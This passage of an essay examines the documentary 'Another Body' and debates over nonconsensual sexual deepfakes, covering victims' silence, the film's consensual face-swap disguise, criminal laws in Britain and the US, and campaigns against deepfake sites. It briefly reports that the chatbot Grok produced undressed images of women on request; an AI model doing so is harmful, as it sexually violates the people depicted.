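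But the same study makes it hard to defend calling misogyny the "root cause" without qualification. Extortionists wanted money, one man took revenge on an ex-boyfriend, and others made deepfakes of male friends to get a laugh. Compton could answer that the jokes about men also rely on contempt for anything unmanly. One perpetrator targeted a friend whom others teased for "acting a bit gay", and the researchers link such behaviour to norms that raise men's status by putting others down. That explains the jokes but hardly the extortion. Misogyny is a better explanation of who appears in public deepfakes, and of why sexual shame works so well against women, than of every maker's motive. Hamlyn's narrower claim, that the abuse grows out of attitudes men also hold offline, is better supported.

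### Silence

Compton also argues that minimising the abuse keeps victims quiet. A woman who expects to hear that a fake is no big deal has little reason to mention it, and she may also fear that speaking will bring the images back. GirlTalkHQ calls this "the silencing effect", a term it takes from Amnesty International. Compton told Martin that there had never been a "digital #MeToo", meaning a moment when many people spoke about digital abuse as they had about sexual assault. She was still calling for one when she spoke to Kent (2024), in *We Need A Digital #MeToo*.

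Victims minimise the abuse too. Gibi told Gizmodo that she gets through the day by convincing herself it isn't that bad, and that hearing otherwise is both a relief and a little scary. Flynn, Powell and colleagues heard similar accounts and suggest that playing the abuse down may help victims cope. A friend who insists that it is terrible could therefore deprive a victim of a way to cope, even while breaking the silence about the abuse.

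### Hamlyn's advice

Hamlyn advises victims not to deal with the abuse alone. He told Martin that they need people around them to confirm that the situation is terrible and to give emotional support, and that they can speak out privately, since doing so in public can bring retaliation. Compton similarly said to Kent that telling "your mum or friends" starts to weaken the shame. This is sensible as long as the mother or friend is on the victim's side. The Bangladeshi student's mother was not, so it matters whom a victim tells first.

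He also rejects the idea that women should protect themselves by leaving the internet. In *The future of deepfakes isn’t memes*, he told Grishpul that the internet is "the most important public forum in human history" and that the task is to make it safe for women to take part. *Another Body* ends with a video celebrating women who put themselves online.

Compton conceded to Brodie that the only guaranteed protection is to have no pictures of yourself online, but said that recommending this would shut women out of civic life. Even that may not protect someone, because other people post pictures too. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues mention abusers who used class photographs and yearbooks.

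Some of the women they interviewed had nevertheless started sharing less. One gave up social media and group chats, and another now sends photographs only to close friends and family. Hamlyn's point works as an argument against telling women to withdraw from online life, but it would be unfair to use it to criticize a woman who chooses to do so.

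## Whether the technology is to blame, and what should be done

Hamlyn does not think the technology itself is to blame. He told Smith that it "isn't intrinsically evil", although people use it to cause harm in the vast majority of cases. He thought it could revolutionize documentary and video journalism by letting anonymous sources show real emotion on camera.

### Is the tool neutral?

Compton gave GirlTalkHQ much the same answer, but unlike Hamlyn, she considered how people build a tool as well as how they use it. She found large models such as ChatGPT scary, partly because their makers had scraped millions of pieces of data without consent. The model behind Taylor's disguise did only one thing, and everyone whose data went into it had agreed.

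The film shows that face-swapping has at least one good use, which is enough to refute the claim that it is "intrinsically evil" but doesn't settle how easy the tool should be to get. If most of what people openly make with it is abusive, a government could reasonably restrict it, as governments restrict poisons that have legitimate uses.

Nudify apps are much harder to defend. They use an ordinary photo-editing technique, filling in part of a picture, which is neutral in Hamlyn's sense. But the apps themselves aren't neutral, because somebody chose to train them on naked bodies and sell them for undressing people. Consensual use is possible in principle, but people have no need to undress photos of themselves.

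Hamlyn does not discuss nudify apps in these interviews, but he told Eye For Film that sites whose "special purpose" is to host non-consensual pornography should shut down. Nudify apps should shut down too if judged by their purpose. Grok, the chatbot that produced undressed images of women on request, is a mixed case because it has many legitimate uses and its maker could have blocked these requests.

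### The face veil and its critics

Hamlyn set two conditions for using deepfakes in a documentary. Everyone involved must consent, including the actor whose face the audience sees, and the filmmakers must tell the audience that they used deepfakes.

The film seems to meet the first condition. The directors offered Taylor the disguise immediately, and Hamlyn told Mullen that, as an engineer, she was excited to "reclaim the technology". Woodward told Martin that the actors were also excited about lending their faces.

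Disclosure is less straightforward, because the audience at first takes an actor's face for Taylor's. Mullen writes that the film reveals the disguise partway through, while The Film Stage's *SXSW Review* praises the directors for revealing it "upfront". Both descriptions could fit a reveal fairly early in the film. Hamlyn wanted to show people who had only seen silly deepfakes of Nicolas Cage what the technology could do, and a warning before the first shot would have spoiled the demonstration. The delay is still a small deception, and Hamlyn's rule does not specify when the disclosure has to come.

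Lisa Kennedy, who reviewed the film for The New York Times in October 2023, wrote that using the technology to protect Taylor and Julia "raises its own ethical questions". She thought the film didn't quite resolve them, despite the filmmakers' compassion and transparency.

The filmmakers hid Taylor's identity mainly for safety. Hamlyn told Mullen that few survivors had spoken out at the time because those who did received a huge amount of abuse, and that 4chan was known for mob harassment. The team consulted cybersecurity experts and expected to become targets themselves. Blurring Taylor's face would also have hidden her, but the audience would not have seen her expressions.

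*After the Rubicon* (2026), from Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford, defends this use, arguing that such disguises can make a documentary more truthful because the alternative is to erase the people it is about. An earlier film, *Welcome to Chechnya*, had covered the faces of LGBTQ refugees with those of activists.

The same essay partly supports Kennedy. The makers of *Roadrunner*, a film about the chef Anthony Bourdain, cloned his voice without telling viewers and met a swift backlash. Some viewers of *American Murder: Gabby Petito* were uncomfortable hearing a dead woman's private diary read in a synthetic voice, even though the makers had disclosed it and involved her family. Taylor's case is easier because she was alive to agree, but viewers still have to trust that nobody altered her expressions, and a less scrupulous director could use the same method to alter them.

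### Hamlyn's case for a crime

Mullen asked what the directors had wanted but not got from President Biden's executive order on AI. "Deepfakes needs to be criminalised," Hamlyn replied. He must have meant nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, since his own film uses many deepfakes of other kinds.

Hamlyn expected that making deepfake abuse a crime would take away the excuse that making or watching these videos is fine because it is legal, since people "defer their ethics to whatever the laws of the land are". He also expected sites such as MrDeepFakes to find it harder to host the videos and make money from them. He thought campaigners could then press Google to stop directing people to the sites, and ask internet providers why they were serving illegal content.

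Hamlyn did not think making deepfake abuse a crime would be enough by itself. He told Eye For Film that he also wanted more police training, resources for victims and laws that make it very difficult for platforms to host deepfakes. He did not object to consensual pornography. Compton told Smith that the dedicated deepfake sites should be shut down, but she had "major reservations" about closing every unpleasant forum because she doubted it would work. Instead, she wanted 4chan to do more about what happens on its boards and Google to stop promoting the worst sites.

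All these interviews include criticism of the police. Hamlyn described the report on Taylor's case as "apathetic and lazy". He said the police dealt with her very poorly even after a family connection got her a detective. Compton told Smith that she didn't think the team had met any victim who had a good experience with the police, and that officers ask questions such as "do you act in porn?"

People who contact a campaign probably have worse stories than average, but others report the same problem. Police told the British poet Helen Mort that they could do nothing because the images of her were fake, according to Human Rights Film Festival Berlin's *Most Deepfakes Are Non-Consensual Porn of Ordinary Women*. But the case of "Jodie", another British victim, which PoliticsHome covered, ended in a conviction.

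Compton told Brodie that without a law nobody instructs the police to act, so a new criminal offence should help with that. But it does not give them a way to trace an anonymous poster who uses a VPN, and Compton thought tracing one was "unbelievably unlikely" even after Britain changed its law.

American law on child sexual abuse images already covered a fabricated picture if its maker had used a photograph of a real child, even when the body was an adult's. Laws protecting adults often required the victim's own body to be in the picture. Because of this gap, survivors were told to check whether any source photograph dated from before they were 18. Hamlyn described someone going through a deepfake frame by frame and wondering whether one picture came from a family holiday at 16. He called this "an impossible task" and said it was likely to re-victimise them. Federal law now covers deepfakes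 of adults too, so fewer victims should need to do this, although the child-image offences still carry heavier penalties.

### A crime without prison

Hamlyn told Mullen that he was "against incarceration", then added that hardly anyone would go to jail anyway because local police forces were so bad. But he also wants the police to be better trained, and if that training worked, courts would convict more people and presumably send some of them to prison.

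Compton had similar doubts. She supported making deepfakes illegal but had "a lot of reservations" about applying the law to individuals, and asked whether imprisoning someone like Mike would solve the problem.

The directors could resolve the contradiction by treating whether something is a crime and how it should be punished as separate questions. A court can fine someone, order unpaid work or make them delete the files. But neither director proposes a penalty in these interviews, and legislators have not shared their reservations. The American law that followed allows up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult.

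Their reluctance is easiest to defend when the perpetrators are children. Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and consent the law finally catches up* describes a 12-year-old girl in West Yorkshire whose school bullies posted a pornographic deepfake of her on Snapchat. She needed the picture removed and the bullying stopped, and it is hard to see how imprisoning her classmates would help with either. But a fine might not stop an adult who targets many women for years.

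A criminal law that the police rarely enforce may not set a moral standard for an anonymous poster. Companies are easier to influence, because they have lawyers, bank accounts and suppliers who do not want to deal with a criminal business. Most of Hamlyn's chain involves companies, so it could work even if few people went to prison.

### How the law has changed

When Hamlyn gave these interviews, no US federal law made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult. Smith reported that sharing one had just become illegal in Britain. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act, but the offence did not take effect until the following January.

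| In force from | Where | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | England and Wales | Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent, or threatening to, became a crime |
| May 2025 | United States | Publishing one without consent became a federal crime |
| February 2026 | England and Wales | Creating one without consent, or asking someone else to, became a crime |
| May 2026 | United States | Platforms had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |

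Both American changes come from the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Congress passed in 2025. One part of the act creates the crimes, and the other gives platforms duties that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

The federal crime is narrower than the one Hamlyn wanted. It covers publishing a deepfake but not creating one, and it applies only if a reasonable person could not tell the deepfake from a real image. This second limit fits his worry that viewers will believe the video, but it fits less well with his view that seeing yourself in the scene is a violation in itself, because a crude fake can also violate someone in that way.

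The removal duty would have been more useful to Taylor, because she could have asked Pornhub and XVideos to take the videos down without first identifying who made them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice and removal process requirement for platforms*, a platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. But a new deepfake made from the same photographs is not an identical copy, so the victim would have to find and report it separately.

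The FTC began enforcement with letters warning a dozen websites to comply, Newsroom America reported on 20 May 2026, the day after the duty took effect. In September, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. Neither the letters nor the reporting page shows how often platforms meet the deadline.

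The best evidence for Hamlyn's chain comes from Britain, where the government announced a plan in April 2024 to make creating a deepfake a crime. McGlynn (2024), in *New Criminal Offence to Create Deepfake Porn*, reported that the largest deepfake abuse website then blocked British users, and that a notorious nudify app soon did the same. Creating a deepfake was not yet a crime. McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, had always argued for criminalisation mainly as a way to end easy access and make the abuse less normal, which is close to Hamlyn's reasoning.

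The timing suggests, but can't prove, that the plan frightened the operators. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the July election. McGlynn objected that it required proof that the maker wanted to cause distress or get sexual gratification. That would make convictions harder and, McGlynn argued, give regulators less power to demand action from platforms. The offence Parliament eventually passed depends on consent instead.

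It is much less clear whether these laws change anyone's morals. In the ten-country survey, people in countries with specific laws still reported making deepfakes, though the survey could not show how many they would have made without those laws. Rosie Morris, who made a film about Helen Mort, told the Berlin festival that laws "aren't going to stop people doing things" and that the culture needed questioning. Hamlyn would agree about the culture. He told Martin that things would probably get worse unless both young men's attitudes and access to the sites changed.

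### Cutting off the sites

My Image My Choice's petition, *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*, calls on governments and corporations to block the sites, and names Google, Verizon and Visa as companies that enable and profit from the abuse. According to the petition, MrDeepFakes had more than 14 million hits a month and was the first Google result for "deepfake porn". The petition has 58,023 signatures.

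Hamlyn's main example of what a provider could do was Verizon. He told Smith that Verizon had blocked MrDeepFakes for a while and later unblocked it. He didn't explain why, but if he is right, blocking was technically possible and Verizon chose to stop. A block would mostly deter casual visitors, since anyone with a VPN can get around it.

The American removal duty does not fill this gap. It applies to platforms that host users' posts, a description that doesn't fit search engines well, and the Act exempts broadband providers. Campaigners therefore still have to persuade Google and Verizon, as they did in 2023.

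They have gained powerful allies in state and territory attorneys general. On 26 August 2025, three months after the Take It Down Act became law, 47 attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal (National Association of Attorneys General, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025). Compton had named four of those six companies to Mullen in 2023. In the letter to search engines, the attorneys general asked for safeguards such as warnings and redirects, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2025).

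Hamlyn predicted that this kind of pressure would follow a change in the law. But the letters were requests, and they do not show that the companies complied. The overlap between the lists also does not show that the campaign inspired the letters, since anyone who asks how these sites get visitors and money will arrive at the same companies. UltraViolet's *RECLAIM THE DOMAIN*, a separate campaign, also demands that Google remove the sites from its results.

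Search companies were slow to act in Britain. *UK search engines are now promoting tutorials* (Amoakuh, 2024) described an investigation by the magazine Glamour, which found that Google, Bing and Yahoo still displayed tutorials for making deepfake porn ten months after sharing it became a crime. Hamlyn could reply that creating it, which the tutorials taught, was still legal then.

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that its forums and videos were gone. In a notice on the site, the operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss made it impossible to continue. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites research showing that in November 2023 the site held about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views.

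The closure fits the idea that such a site depends on ordinary suppliers and that one of them can bring it down, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the chain. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act only a week earlier, and the President had not yet signed it. The provider may have acted in anticipation of the law or for an unrelated reason. The only account of the cause comes from the people who ran the site, and their notice doesn't include the provider's name or its reasons.

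The petition got the result it asked for, but there is no evidence that it caused it. The same caution applies to the Act, which Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces to two high school students whose classmates had made fake nudes of them in October 2023, and whose families asked Congress to act.

### Free speech and enforcement

Miers, an American law scholar, accepts that the abuse is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform that ignores a valid request risks action by the FTC, but the law firm ZwillGen explains that the Act protects platforms from claims over removals even when the material turns out to be lawful. A cautious company with 48 hours to decide will therefore delete material before establishing whether it is lawful.

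Hamlyn should take this objection seriously, because the lawful material most at risk includes the consensual pornography he says he isn't attacking. A performer's rival or a hostile stranger could send a false complaint. The case for speed is still strong, since strangers can copy a video many times while a court considers whether it is lawful. Congress could keep the deadline and give uploaders a way to appeal, which the Act does not require.

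Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) agreed that people should shun these apps but thought the law was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He also argued that a badly drafted law does not help form norms, and that this one let Elon Musk pose as a free-speech martyr.

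That directly challenges Hamlyn's belief that people take their ethics from the law, and I think Masnick is right about laws that courts strike down. The objection is weaker against a carefully drafted law that makes publishing deepfakes a crime, because such a law punishes what someone did to a particular person and doesn't restrict general image-editing software.

The other common objection is that removal is futile. Henry Ajder told Angler in 2021 that malicious deepfake tools should be as difficult as possible to find and use, though he compared them to Pandora's box and said another would appear whenever someone took one down. A replacement for MrDeepFakes would have to rebuild a large collection and attract the old site's visitors, and every search engine or payment company that refused to help would slow it down.

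Cutting off search results and card payments works better against websites than against private sharing. A teenager who makes a fake nude on a phone and sends it to a group chat needs neither to reach an audience. The victim then depends on a school or police officer to take the report seriously.
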